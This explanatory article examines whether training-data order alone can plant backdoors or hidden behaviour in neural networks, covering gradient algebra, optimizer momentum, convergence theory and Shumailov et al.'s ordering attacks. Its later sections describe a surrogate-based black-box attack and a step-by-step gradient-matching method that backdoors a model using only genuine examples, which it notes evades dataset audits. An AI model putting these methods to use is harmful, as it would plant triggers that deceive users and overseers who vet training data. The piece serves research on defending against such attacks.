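# Can the order of training data alone plant hidden behaviour in a model?

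## What would it mean for order alone to change a model?

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training goes through examples in small groups and adjusts the weights slightly after each group. Engineers usually shuffle the examples at random, but two runs on the same examples in different orders end with different weights. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) reported in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker who controlled only how the examples were supplied could steer what a network learned.

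If order alone can plant hidden behaviour, reading the training data is not enough to vet a model. But a change caused by order could be anything from a trivial difference in the last decimal places to a planted behaviour that nobody would suspect. Trivial differences are certain, but the claim that order can plant a behaviour is much stronger, and it needs some definitions before any evidence can count for or against it.

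### How training works

A network that sorts photographs of pets might give each photograph one probability for "cat" and another for "dog". The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. It is close to zero when the correct label gets a high probability and large when it gets a low one. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to move each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

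The program rarely does this for one photograph at a time, and almost never for all of them at once. It takes a batch, averages the gradients of the examples in it, and makes a single update:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the batch

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Before each epoch, the program normally shuffles the examples with a pseudorandom generator. The generator's output depends entirely on a starting number, called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same shuffle.

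Order can change a model because the training program computes each gradient at the weights that earlier updates produced. Shumailov and colleagues explain that shuffling has a statistical purpose. If every batch is equally likely to come next, the batch gradient matches the gradient of the whole dataset on average, though any single batch may be far off. This guarantee depends on a fair draw, and they note that in practice hardly anyone tests or enforces that fairness.

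The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a sense of scale. Training updated the 32-billion-parameter model 1.1 million times, each time on a batch of 19,922,944 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of about 22 trillion tokens. The learning rate peaked at 0.00015.

Language models also go through several kinds of training one after another. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that practitioners call a combination of phases a "recipe" because it fixes their order. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. In this phase, the model learns to predict the next token of text such as web pages, code and books. Frontier models now add a midtraining stage before any further training, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*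 (2026). In *K2-Horizon*, that stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during the first and largest part. The final window is the last stretch of such data before the model learns to follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next and trains the model on worked examples of good answers. Preference tuning pushes it towards answers that a human or automated judge scores higher. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the updates make the successful ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. The order of the stages also varies. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning before its last round of supervised fine-tuning.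 *What Broke & Why* also notes that reinforcement learning cannot reward an attempt the model never makes, so the earlier stages limit what this stage can do.

### Backdoors, poisoning and hidden behaviour

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on attacks against models of tabular data, gives the usual formal definition. In it, F is the network, x is an ordinary input, and T(x) is the same input with the trigger added. The attacker wants F(T(x)) to equal a chosen label for every x, while F(x) stays almost exactly what a clean model would give. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

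The established way to plant hidden behaviour in a model is data poisoning. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces it to a 2017 attack named BadNets, in which the attacker pastes a small patch onto some training images and changes their labels to the target class. The network learns to associate the patch with that class. This works well, but it leaves evidence in the dataset. Somebody who looks through the images can find the patch, and many of the defences NIST lists search for training examples that differ from the rest.

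Tampering with order leaves no inserted or modified samples to find. In NIST's scheme, an attacker with "training data control" inserts or modifies samples. Control over the source code is a separate capability, and NIST lists the random number generator as one example. An attacker who only reorders the data belongs under source code control, even if the result looks just like poisoning from outside.

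Hidden behaviour is a broader notion than a backdoor. It means any disposition that ordinary tests of the finished model do not show, with or without a trigger. For example, a model that screens job applications might do well on every benchmark but mark down people from one particular town. It does this without a trigger, and nobody notices because the tests contain too few applicants from that town.

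### Four interventions on six photographs

People use "data ordering" for at least four different operations, and much of the confusion about what order can do comes from failing to distinguish them. Suppose the whole dataset is six labelled photographs, three of cats (c1, c2, c3) and three of dogs (d1, d2, d3), and the program takes them two at a time.

| Intervention | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Would a list of the dataset's contents look different? |
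|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | c1, d1 | c2, d2 | c3, d3 | – |
| Strict reordering | c3, d3 | c1, d1 | c2, d2 | No |
| Regrouping | c1, d2 | c2, d3 | c3, d1 | No |
| Resampling | c1, d1 | c1, d3 | c2, d1 | No, but a count of uses would |
| Staging | c1, c2 | c3, d1 | d2, d3 | No |

Strict reordering keeps the batches intact and changes only their sequence. With three batches, there are six sequences. Even a log of which photographs shared a batch would be the same for all six, unless it also recorded when each batch came.

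Regrouping still uses each photograph once per epoch but batches it with different photographs, which raises the number of possible epochs from six to 90. The grouping matters because each update averages over the photographs in a batch. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) gives an example, though its dataset does contain poison: 10 bad samples among 10,000. At a batch size of one, each epoch has ten updates that come purely from bad samples. At a batch size of two, the number of updates that include bad samples depends only on the grouping, and ranges from five undiluted updates, if the bad samples are all paired with each other, to ten diluted ones, if each is paired with a clean sample. Swapping two photographs within a batch changes nothing beyond rounding error, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms.

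Resampling draws batches from the unchanged dataset but can repeat some examples and leave others out. If each batch can be any two different photographs, there are 3,375 possible epochs. In the table's example, the network trains twice on c1 and d1 and never on c3 or d2, so in effect it learns from a different dataset. A behaviour planted this way is real, but it is weak evidence that *order* caused it. Shumailov and colleagues make similar distinctions with their terms reordering, reshuffling and replacing, and they got their backdoors by replacing.

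Staging means deciding which kind of data comes early and which comes late. Unlike the other three, it describes the resulting pattern rather than the operation that produces it. The staging row above is also an example of regrouping. If the batches had been all-cat and all-dog to begin with, strict reordering would have been enough. A curriculum is a planned sequence, usually from easy to hard. The textbook's example for language models starts with general web pages and moves on to mathematics and code.

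Language-model developers deliberately train in stages, but they seldom hold the contents of the data fixed when they do. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 7.05 trillion tokens of one mixture and then on 8.05 trillion of another, which had more web text and shifted some of the weight from source code to code-reasoning data. Any effect of the second stage could therefore come from the timing of the data or from their contents. To attribute it to timing, one would need a second run with the same total data mixed evenly from start to finish.

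### What would count as a planted behaviour

For order alone to have planted a hidden behaviour, three conditions must hold. The model must respond in a particular way to a particular kind of input, not just perform worse overall. Ordinary tests, such as accuracy on fresh examples or scores on standard benchmarks, must fail to show the behaviour. And the behaviour must be absent when the model is trained on the same data in a different order.

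Many real order effects do not amount to hidden behaviour. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), an attacker chooses a short run of examples from a set of 60,000 to put at the start of training, and changes no image or label. By the fourth epoch, all four versions of the attack had lowered accuracy compared with a clean run. But the loss was modest and had no particular target, and it showed up in accuracy, which is the first thing people measure.

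One comparison run is not enough to check the third condition. A behaviour might turn up by chance in, say, one random shuffle out of five, in which case an attacker who produces it has shown little. The check needs to compare how often the behaviour appears with the chosen order and how often it appears across many ordinary shuffles.

Everything else has to stay fixed as well, and changing the seed to reorder the data does not ensure this, because programs often use the same seed to set the starting weights. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a problem with starting weights in the training of the company's SmolLM3 model. The engineers had split the model across processors and by mistake started each part from the same seed, which left the starting weights correlated. The loss curve looked fine. They caught the problem only at around one trillion tokens, when test scores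 lagged behind those of an older and smaller model, and they restarted the run. Data order did not cause the problem, but a comparison across seeds would have mixed the effects of data order with those of the starting weights.

*K2-Horizon* comes close to a natural experiment on data order at full scale. Four of its models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, the 3.7-billion-parameter and 36-billion models in one order and the 7-billion and 32-billion models in another. Their loss curves, once rescaled, nearly coincide. But no size was trained in both orders, so any difference in behaviour between the two pairs could equally come from size or design. The similar loss curves don't rule out hidden behaviour either, because a rare response barely affects the average loss.

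### Who decides the order

In a small project, a few settings in the data loader control the order of the training data. The data loader is the code that fetches examples and passes them to the network. The documentation for *torch.utils.data*, part of the widely used training library PyTorch, lists these settings. Shuffling is off unless the programmer turns it on. A "sampler" can set the sequence of examples, and a "batch sampler" can also set how they are grouped.

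Language-model training adds a step before that. In *Optimizing Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues describe the common practice of joining documents end to end, cutting the result into chunks and shuffling the chunks. The code that cuts the text therefore helps determine which text stays together, and one document may end up in several places.

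In a large run, many more components can affect the order of the data. Shumailov and colleagues list those an attacker could exploit: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk itself, the sampling software, the manager of distributed storage, and the prefetching code that loads data ahead of time. Different organisations may control them. Order can also easily change by accident. Just after starting the SmolLM3 training run, Hugging Face's engineers replaced a slow data loader, and the loss curve turned noisy. The new loader was reading each document's sequences consecutively, so one long, poor-quality code file could fill an entire batch. The engineers fixed this by shuffling the sequences beforehand, with a different seed for each epoch.

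In *K2-Horizon*, as is usual, the system splits each batch across many processors and combines their gradients before updating the weights, so it makes almost no difference which processor handles which example, though it would matter if a processor fetched the wrong examples. Because of restarts, a complete list of the batches processed would include many whose updates the final model did not keep. An automatic monitor checked the largest model's loss every 30 minutes and could return the run to a saved checkpoint, and engineers sent it back further 40 times during pretraining.

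The people who set the data schedule also decide the order of training data. For SmolLM3, they planned three main stages of 8, 2 and 1.1 trillion tokens, and kept the best mathematics and code for late in training because they believed late data strongly influence the final model. Some of these decisions are made during training, as when the earlier SmolLM2 lagged in mathematics and code and the team built and added new datasets.

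Another model can also be used to make the choice. Hugging Face tried automated methods for setting data proportions but returned to manual tuning because the automated methods did no better. In the 2021 attack, the attacker trained a small surrogate network alongside the target and used its losses to choose what the target would train on next.

Insiders can reach training systems. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with its model training. Users on Chinese social media described injected code and altered parameters. The report doesn't indicate that anyone changed the order of the training data.

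A person with that kind of access could use a simpler attack than reordering the data. *CatBack* describes code poisoning, in which a doctored loader adds the trigger to examples on their way to the network. Both attacks leave the stored dataset clean, but an auditor could detect code poisoning by comparing what the network received with what is on disk. A pure ordering attack would be harder to detect because every example would match, so the auditor would have to check when each one arrived and which others arrived with it.

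## How does the order of examples get into the weights?

Order matters because each update changes the weights used to compute the next gradient. A few lines of algebra give the size of this effect for two batches, A and B.

### Two batches in either order

A batch's gradient changes as the weights change, and the Hessian describes how fast. It is a table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry measures how much the gradient for one weight changes when another weight moves slightly. The entries are large where the loss curves sharply, so that even a short step alters the gradient, and zero where the loss is a straight slope, since the gradient there is constant. For a model with a billion weights, the table would have a billion billion entries, but a program can multiply it by a gradient without writing it out.

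An update on A moves the weights by minus the learning rate times A's gradient. Multiplying that move by B's Hessian gives the change in B's gradient:

B's gradient after A ≈ B's original gradient − learning rate × (B's Hessian × A's gradient)

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, calls the original gradient the "content term" and the correction the "entanglement term". The correction exists only because A came first. The update on B multiplies it by the learning rate again, so it reaches the weights multiplied by the learning rate squared:

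weights after A, then B ≈ starting weights − learning rate × (A's gradient + B's gradient) + learning rate² × (B's Hessian × A's gradient)

In the opposite order, the last term becomes A's Hessian times B's gradient, and nothing else changes.

Take a model with a single weight, w. A's loss is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. B's loss is (3/2)(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1 and curves three times as sharply. The gradients are w − 1 and 3(w + 1), and the Hessians are 1 and 3. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

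- **A, then B.** A's gradient at 0 is −1, so w moves to 0.1. B's gradient there is 3.3, where at 0 it would have been 3, and w moves to 0.1 − 0.33 = −0.23.
- **B, then A.** B's gradient at 0 is 3, so w moves to −0.3. A's gradient there is −1.3, where at 0 it would have been −1, and w moves to −0.3 + 0.13 = −0.17.

Both orders would end at −0.2 without the corrections, which move the results 0.06 apart. At half the learning rate, the two orders end at −0.1075 and −0.0925, a gap of 0.015. The gap falls to a quarter because it is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

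For two losses of this shape, the gap equals the learning rate squared, times the two curvatures, times the distance between their lowest points (here 0.01 × 1 × 3 × 2). If both batches pulled w towards the same value, their order would make no difference. With more than one weight, order can matter even when the two losses share a lowest point, because they may curve in different directions.

### A whole epoch

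The same reasoning works for any number of batches. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, derives a general expansion, which for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the simple update rule used so far) comes to this:

weights after the epoch ≈ starting weights − learning rate × (sum of all the batches' gradients) + learning rate² × (sum, over every pair of batches, of the later one's Hessian × the earlier one's gradient)

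The gradients and Hessians in the formula are all computed at the starting weights. Strict reordering can change only the sum over pairs of batches, not the plain sum of gradients. An epoch of 1,000 batches has 499,500 pairs. Swapping two neighbouring batches changes the contribution of one pair, and reversing the epoch changes the contribution of every pair. The formula leaves out terms with the cube or higher powers of the learning rate, so it is accurate only while the weights have not moved far.

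Regrouping examples into batches of equal size also doesn't change the sum of gradients, because every example still counts once. Resampling does change the sum, so an attacker who can resample gets an effect proportional to the learning rate. An attacker who can only reorder or regroup gets an effect proportional to the square of the learning rate, which is 0.0000000225 at K2-Horizon's peak rate of 0.00015.

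### Why optimizer memory makes the effect larger

Plain SGD uses each gradient once and then discards it. Developers normally train language models with optimizers such as AdamW, which also keep running averages of past gradients. The simplest version of this memory is momentum. At each step, the new memory is, say, 0.9 times the old memory plus 0.1 times the current gradient, and the weights move by the learning rate times the memory.

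A gradient therefore takes effect gradually: 10% of it in its own step, 9% in the next, and so on. At the end of a 16-step stretch, the first batch's gradient has had 16 steps to act and carries a weight of 0.815, while the last batch's gradient carries a weight of only 0.100. Sweeney gives these figures for AdamW with the usual setting of 0.9. The plain sum of gradients has become a weighted sum in which the weights depend on position, so reordering now changes it. The effect is "first order", meaning proportional to the learning rate itself. For plain SGD it is "second order", meaning proportional to the square. (In these terms "order" refers to the power of the learning rate and has nothing to do with the sequence of the data.)

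Adding momentum to the example above, with an empty memory at the start, shows the difference:

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Result of A, then B | Result of B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 0.1 | −0.2300 | −0.1700 | 0.0600 |
| Plain SGD | 0.05 | −0.1075 | −0.0925 | 0.0150 |
| Momentum | 0.1 | −0.0113 | −0.0467 | 0.0354 |
| Momentum | 0.05 | −0.0056 | −0.0234 | 0.0178 |

With momentum, halving the learning rate only halves the gap. At a rate of 0.1, the gap is still smaller than with plain SGD, but real training uses much lower rates. At 0.00015, plain SGD would give a gap of about 0.00000014 and momentum a gap of about 0.000054, about 400 times as large. Momentum also reverses the direction of the gap, so that A has more influence when it comes first, because it has had longer to act.

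To test the theory, Sweeney trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on mathematics and code for a while, then saved the weights and the optimizer's state. From that checkpoint, he ran the same set of 16-block orderings at several learning rates, with steps reproducible to the last bit, and measured how the variance between orderings grew with the learning rate. On a logarithmic plot, the slope was 4.00 for plain SGD, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83 for AdamW. Because variance scales with the square of the effect's size, doubling the learning rate multiplies the effect by four for plain SGD, by two for momentum and by slightly less than two for AdamW.

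This replay used one model and one pair of subjects. A broader set of runs gave AdamW a slope of only 1.20, but those runs warmed up separately at each learning rate and so compared different starting states. Correcting for that raised the slope to 1.86. Sweeney also lengthened the memory as the learning rate fell, so that it always covered the same distance of training, and the effect became second order again. This suggests that the memory was the cause. He also cites independent work by Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), who found that momentum amplified sensitivity to order and that resetting the optimizer's memory made it collapse.

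Under simple momentum, much of the first-order gap is temporary. When the stretch ends, the memory still holds most of the effect of the latest gradients, and later steps apply it. With a setting of 0.9, a gradient has had 99% of its effect after 44 steps, and after that its exact position hardly matters. AdamW can leave a more lasting difference because it also divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. A gradient that arrives while that measure is high moves the weight less, and later steps don't make up for it.

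The curvature effect, by contrast, keeps growing as the stretch gets longer. In Sweeney's calculations for AdamW, the largest curvature coefficient rises from 11.5 at 16 steps to more than 15,000 at 256. The memory coefficient levels off, rising from 29.2 at 16 steps to 89.8 at 128 and 90.0 at 256. Which effect dominates in a real run also depends on the learning rate, the gradients and the Hessians.

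### Why random shuffling mostly cancels the effect

In a random shuffle, example A comes before example B half the time, so the difference between the two orders averages out over many shuffles. Sweeney calculates the total effect by dividing a training run into short windows. If the program shuffles each window independently, the resulting shifts in the weights point in unrelated directions, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of windows. If every window has the same bias in its order, the total grows in proportion to the number of windows. After 10,000 windows, the total would be around 100 times a single window's shift with independent shuffling and 10,000 times with the bias. The calculation assumes that later training damps earlier shifts, and Sweeney did not test it on a full-length run.

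LeDoux gives a similar account and tried to measure the effect in a small network learning modular arithmetic. About 85% of the length of each epoch's total gradient came from the part that depended on order, even with fresh random shuffles. Sweeney points out that a large share of each step does not imply a large difference in where training ends.

Order effects don't cancel out if every epoch uses the same order. This happens when the program shuffles once and reuses the result, or does not shuffle at all. In the one-weight example at a learning rate of 0.1, w settles at about −0.62 if the order is always "A, then B" and at about −0.46 if it is always "B, then A". With a fresh shuffle each epoch, w ends up moving around between those values. The effects of a sorted curriculum can also add up, because it pushes the weights in a consistent direction.

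Even when the examples are shuffled randomly, the effects of their order cancel only on average over many runs. A developer usually trains a large model once, so some of those effects can remain. There are also few later windows to offset the effects of the last windows in the run.

A lower learning rate shrinks the remaining difference. At 0.01, the two fixed orders settle at −0.51 and −0.50, and as the rate approaches zero, both approach −0.5, the lowest point of the combined loss. Both losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and their sum has one lowest point, so order can only delay reaching it or leave a small error. A neural network's loss is not convex. It has many separate low regions, which may correspond to different ways of doing the task, and a small early difference can determine which one training enters. If a ridge between two such regions lay at w = −0.2, the two orders in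 the original example would leave the weight on opposite sides of it, and further training would move the two results apart.

### The worst order and the best order

Most of the theory about order concerns how quickly training approaches a solution. Much of this speed depends on a running total, in training order, of the differences between each example's gradient and the average gradient of the whole dataset. The total always returns to zero at the end of a full epoch, but the order determines how far from zero it gets before then. *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence* (Mohtashami, Stich and Jaggi, 2022) proves a bound on training speed that depends on this distance.

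In their example, half the training examples pull one way and half pull the other way with equal strength. With 10,000 examples and a pull of one unit each, the running total reaches 5,000 if all of one kind come first. It typically peaks at a little under 100 if the examples are randomly shuffled, and never exceeds one if the two kinds strictly alternate.

*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (Das, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2022) analyses an adversary who chooses the order of the examples in every epoch. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows every example's loss function, the solution and all the weights so far. The table gives the squared distance from the solution after K epochs of n examples, for large enough K and ignoring constants and logarithms.

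| How the examples arrive | Squared distance from the solution | With n = 10,000 and K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws that allow repeats | 1/(nK) | 0.000001 |
| A fresh shuffle each epoch | 1/(nK²) | 0.00000001 |
| An order the adversary chooses | 1/K² | 0.0001 |

The adversary makes the squared distance worse by a factor of n, which is a serious slowdown. But with a suitable learning rate, the distance still shrinks to zero as the epochs accumulate. The theorem assumes that the overall problem is roughly bowl-shaped and has exactly one solution. Under those assumptions, even an all-knowing adversary who can only reorder the examples cannot make training converge to anything other than that solution.

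Das and colleagues also prove a version for a wider class of problems, which may have many equally good solutions. This version guarantees only that training approaches the set of solutions, without specifying which one. If two solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently on unusual inputs, the theorem doesn't rule out an adversary using the order of examples to choose between them.

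How much a well-chosen order can improve on a random one depends on the problem. *Permutation-Based SGD* (Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos, 2021) shows that for suitably smooth, convex losses of a single weight, some sequence of orders makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of epochs. The same sequence works from any starting weight, because two runs that use identical orders get closer together with every epoch. The proof shows that such a sequence exists but does not give a way to find it.

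With more weights, the exponential gain can disappear. In one of their examples, with two weights and two training examples, both possible orders push the weights off the solution in the same direction, so no sequence of orders can cancel the error. For quadratic losses, though, they found a simple improvement called FlipFlop, which reverses the order every second epoch. A batch that came early in one epoch comes late in the next, so the effects of position partly cancel.

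*GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) gives a practical method for finding good orders. During training, the method subtracts the previous epoch's average gradient from each example's gradient. It then gives the difference a plus or minus sign, choosing the one that keeps the running total of signed differences smaller. In the next epoch, the plus examples come first in their existing order, followed by the minus examples in reverse. This also keeps the running total small when the differences are added without these signs, and Lu and colleagues prove that training then converges faster than with random shuffling. In experiments on images and text, GraB lowered the loss faster than random shuffling, while FlipFlop did about as well as random shuffling.

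Lu and colleagues saved the order from the final epoch of one run and used it throughout a new run. The saved order worked about as well as the full method for a simple convex classifier of handwritten digits, but not for a small neural network classifying photographs. Their explanation is that a good order depends on which solution the network is approaching, and a neural network has many possible solutions. An attacker who worked out an order in a trial run could have the same problem, and might need to adapt the order during the real training.

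They also note that reordering the batches without changing their contents loses much of the benefit, because there are fewer things to arrange. A dataset of 50,000 examples in batches of 100 has only 500 batches to order. Strict reordering therefore gives less control than regrouping examples into new batches, at least over training speed.

### Choosing examples to steer a learner

Machine teaching, the study of how to choose training examples that lead a learner to a known target, comes closest to a theory of deliberate steering. Early researchers looked for the smallest dataset that would teach the target. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) study a teacher who supplies one example at a time and watches how the learner responds. One use they describe is an attack in which someone feeds fake clicks to a recommendation system that learns as it runs.

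Their teacher picks examples with an exact formula for how an update changes the learner's distance from the target:

new squared distance = old squared distance + learning rate² × (squared length of the gradient) − 2 × learning rate × (overlap between the gradient and the remaining error)

The overlap is large when the update moves the weights towards the target. At each step, the teacher chooses the example that brings the weights closest to the target. A large gradient counts against an example because the update can overshoot. In practice, the teacher tends to start with easy examples and move to harder ones, as in a curriculum.

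Under favourable conditions, teaching is extremely fast. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so going from an error of one in a thousand to one in a million takes only about twice as many. But Liu and colleagues' guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The learner is a linear model with a convex loss, trained by plain SGD.
- The teacher knows the learner's current weights, learning rate, loss function and internal representation of the data, as well as the target weights.
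- For the fastest results, the teacher can invent examples, blend existing ones or rescale them. If the teacher can only rescale, the pool must contain examples that pull in enough different directions.
- The target is the set of weights with the lowest expected loss, so the teacher is speeding up a journey that ordinary training would make anyway.

Liu and colleagues weaken some of these assumptions with one teacher that sees only the learner's outputs and another that learns to imitate the learner. In a test on a real image network, they taught only the final layer, with the rest already trained. A later paper, *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), describes the original teacher as one that "knows almost everything about the learner" and moves towards one that knows much less. In *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (2023), Zhang, Cao and colleagues extend the theory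 to targets that are functions with no fixed list of weights. Their aim is still to reach the target quickly.

The teacher can also repeat some examples and ignore others, so this is resampling rather than reordering. In the one-weight example, a teacher who can pick A or B freely at every step can bring w close to any value between −1 and 1. If the teacher must use each of them once per epoch, w ends up between −0.62 and −0.46 at a learning rate of 0.1. Lowering the learning rate narrows this second range but not the first.

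Liu and colleagues compared their teacher with ordinary SGD on the same selected examples. Training was faster with the teacher's sequence, and they concluded that order matters. But the SGD run did not account for how often the teacher had used each example, so some of the advantage could come from repetition.

Finding the best sequence outright is also impossible in practice. With 100 examples and 50 steps, there are 100⁵⁰ sequences, a one followed by 100 zeros. The teacher instead chooses the best next step each time, which does not always give the best sequence.

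### Can the effect be aimed?

Over a short stretch of training, an attacker can order the data to raise or lower the loss on a particular text. Sweeney's formula for AdamW, which treats the optimizer's running measure of gradient size as fixed, scores each training block by how strongly its gradient pushes that loss up or down. Under this formula, early positions carry more weight, so sorting the blocks by score produces the largest possible change in the chosen direction. He compared the formula's predictions with real fine-tuning, using 64 orderings in each of four cases. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, although the actual changes were smaller than predicted.

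That still falls well short of planting a backdoor. Sweeney targeted a single direction in weight space, over 16 steps. A backdoor constrains the model's answers both with and without the trigger, which places many conditions on the weights at once. An attacker who cannot alter the data can use only the gradients and Hessians of ordinary examples. If no example contains anything like the trigger, it is unclear which of them would push the model towards the response the attacker wants.

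The number of possible orders doesn't show whether an attacker could plant a given behaviour. An epoch of 1,000 batches contains 499,500 pairs, whose ordering could shift the weights in many directions, so some combination might produce the behaviour. But the attacker can't order each pair independently, because if A comes before B and B before C, then A must come before C. The effect of each pair is also small, and the combined effect has to persist through the rest of training.

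No theorem discussed here shows that a suitable order exists for a chosen behaviour, or that an attacker could find it in time. The convergence results concern the distance to a solution or the size of the gradient, and machine teaching assumes a simple learner and an unusually well-informed teacher. Because a neural network has many solutions, order has more scope to affect which one training reaches, but its effects are also harder to predict. Algebra shows that order changes the weights, but experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can use it to plant a particular behaviour.

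## Has anyone planted a backdoor without altering any data?

Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors without altering any data in 2021, in two small networks. One sorted photographs into classes and the other sorted news articles by topic, and both trained only on genuine examples. But the attacker could repeat some examples and leave out others, so the backdoors came from resampling. When the researchers strictly reordered or regrouped the examples, they attacked only the networks' accuracy.

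### What the attacker knows

The attacker works from inside the code that fetches examples and passes them to the network. A "white-box" attacker can also read the network's weights and compute its loss directly, while a "black-box" attacker cannot see the network and knows nothing about the dataset in advance.

The black-box attacker makes up for this with a surrogate, a second network that trains on the same batches as the target. During the first epoch, the attacker passes every batch on unchanged while recording its examples and training the surrogate. From the second epoch on, the attacker computes the surrogate's loss on each recorded example, sorts the examples by loss and supplies them in that order, while the surrogate continues to train alongside the target.

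The surrogate can be much weaker than the target. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the target was ResNet-18 and the surrogate was LeNet-5, a far simpler network from the 1990s. LeNet-5 was good enough because the attacker only needs a rough idea of which examples are hard for the target.

Ideally, the attacker would sort by the Hessian-gradient term, which is where order enters the weights, but computing it is expensive. Shumailov and colleagues use the loss instead, because examples that a network gets badly wrong tend to have large gradients. They tried four sorting policies. For six examples with losses of 1 to 6, these give the following sequences:

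- **Low to high:** 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
- **High to low:** 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1
- **Oscillating inward:** 6, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3
- **Oscillating outward:** 4, 3, 5, 2, 6, 1

The attacker can sort whole batches (strict reordering) or sort individual examples and then divide the sequence into new batches (regrouping).

### How much damage sorting did

The table gives accuracy on fresh test examples, with the range across the four policies. CIFAR-100 is a harder set of photographs with 100 classes, and AGNews is the set of news articles.

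| Dataset | No attack | Strict reordering | Regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

On CIFAR-10, strict reordering lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points and regrouping lowered it by about 60. Regrouping does more damage because random batches resemble each other. A random batch of 32 photographs mixes easy and hard ones, so the average loss varies between batches only about 18% as much as the loss varies between photographs, and sorting the batches produces little contrast. Sorting the photographs first produces batches that are almost entirely easy or almost entirely hard. Shumailov and colleagues also conclude from their algebra that sorting has more effect when the gradients vary widely around their average, and that averaging over a batch reduces this variation.

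The regrouping figures for photographs understate the damage. Each score in the table comes from the epoch with the best test loss, and for regrouping that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only recording. The 26% to 31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects one epoch of ordinary training. In almost all later epochs, the network did about as well as random guessing, which is 10% with ten classes, so the true drop in accuracy was closer to 80 points than to 60.

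The strict reordering figures probably overstate the effect of order. Developers usually crop and rotate training photographs at random, with new crops each epoch, so the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. In the main experiment, the attacker recorded the first epoch's batches, including the crops, and then replayed them, so the network lost that variety as well as the random order. Its training accuracy rose above 99%, compared with 95.5% in the normal run, while its test accuracy fell, as you would expect if it was memorising a fixed set of pictures.

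In an appendix, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the experiment with fresh batches and fresh crops in every epoch, and sorted those batches by loss. The damage from reordering on CIFAR-10 nearly disappeared. They call this version "resampled", but it is not resampling in the sense used here. Since the batches and the crops both changed, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Either way, the 11 to 12 points don't cleanly measure the effect of order alone. The AGNews result supports this, since text isn't cropped and strict reordering made almost no difference there.

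An attack on a single epoch can have lasting effects. Shumailov and colleagues interfered only with epoch 10 and shuffled the data normally in every other epoch. The most damaging version filled each batch with photographs of one class, and the network had not fully recovered 90 epochs later. They also report that putting the batches in low-to-high order during that epoch left accuracy 3 points lower at epoch 100. Their error bars show variation between batches, not between repeated runs, so part of the 3 points could be due to chance.

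They also tried sorting on a problem with only two weights, fitting a straight line to noisy points. When they sorted the points by error and supplied them one at a time, the weights kept swinging around the correct values. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the swings much wider. With batches of four, the weights settled at the correct values. This agrees with the convergence theory for problems with a single solution, where a hostile order can delay training or leave an error but cannot make it converge to a different solution.

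None of this amounts to hidden behaviour, because anybody who measures accuracy will see the damage.

### Building a poisoned update from clean examples

To plant a backdoor, the attacker relies on the fact that a batch affects the weights only through its average gradient. Two batches with the same average gradient change the network in the same way, whatever their pictures show. The attacker can therefore use only genuine pictures, chosen so that their average gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch.

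Earlier attacks had to alter examples. Even "clean-label" attacks, in which every label looks correct, insert crafted images. *Narcissus* (2022) describes one that needs only 0.05% of the training set to be crafted examples.

The method of Shumailov and colleagues, called gradient matching, works as follows:

1. The attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger and labels the copies with the target class.
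2. The attacker computes the gradient that this poisoned batch would produce. A white-box attacker uses the network's own weights, and a black-box attacker uses the surrogate's.
3. The attacker draws 300 random batches of genuine images and computes the gradient of each.
4. The network receives the genuine batch whose gradient is closest to the poisoned one. It never receives the poisoned images.

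The weights change after each update, so the attacker has to search again for the next batch.

It isn't obvious that a close match should exist. Shumailov and colleagues argue that the average gradient of a large batch roughly follows a bell curve, so that enough random draws will eventually land near any target. For a model with one weight, they estimate the number of draws as:

draws ≈ ln(p) / ln(1 − 2 × (ε/σ) × φ(z))

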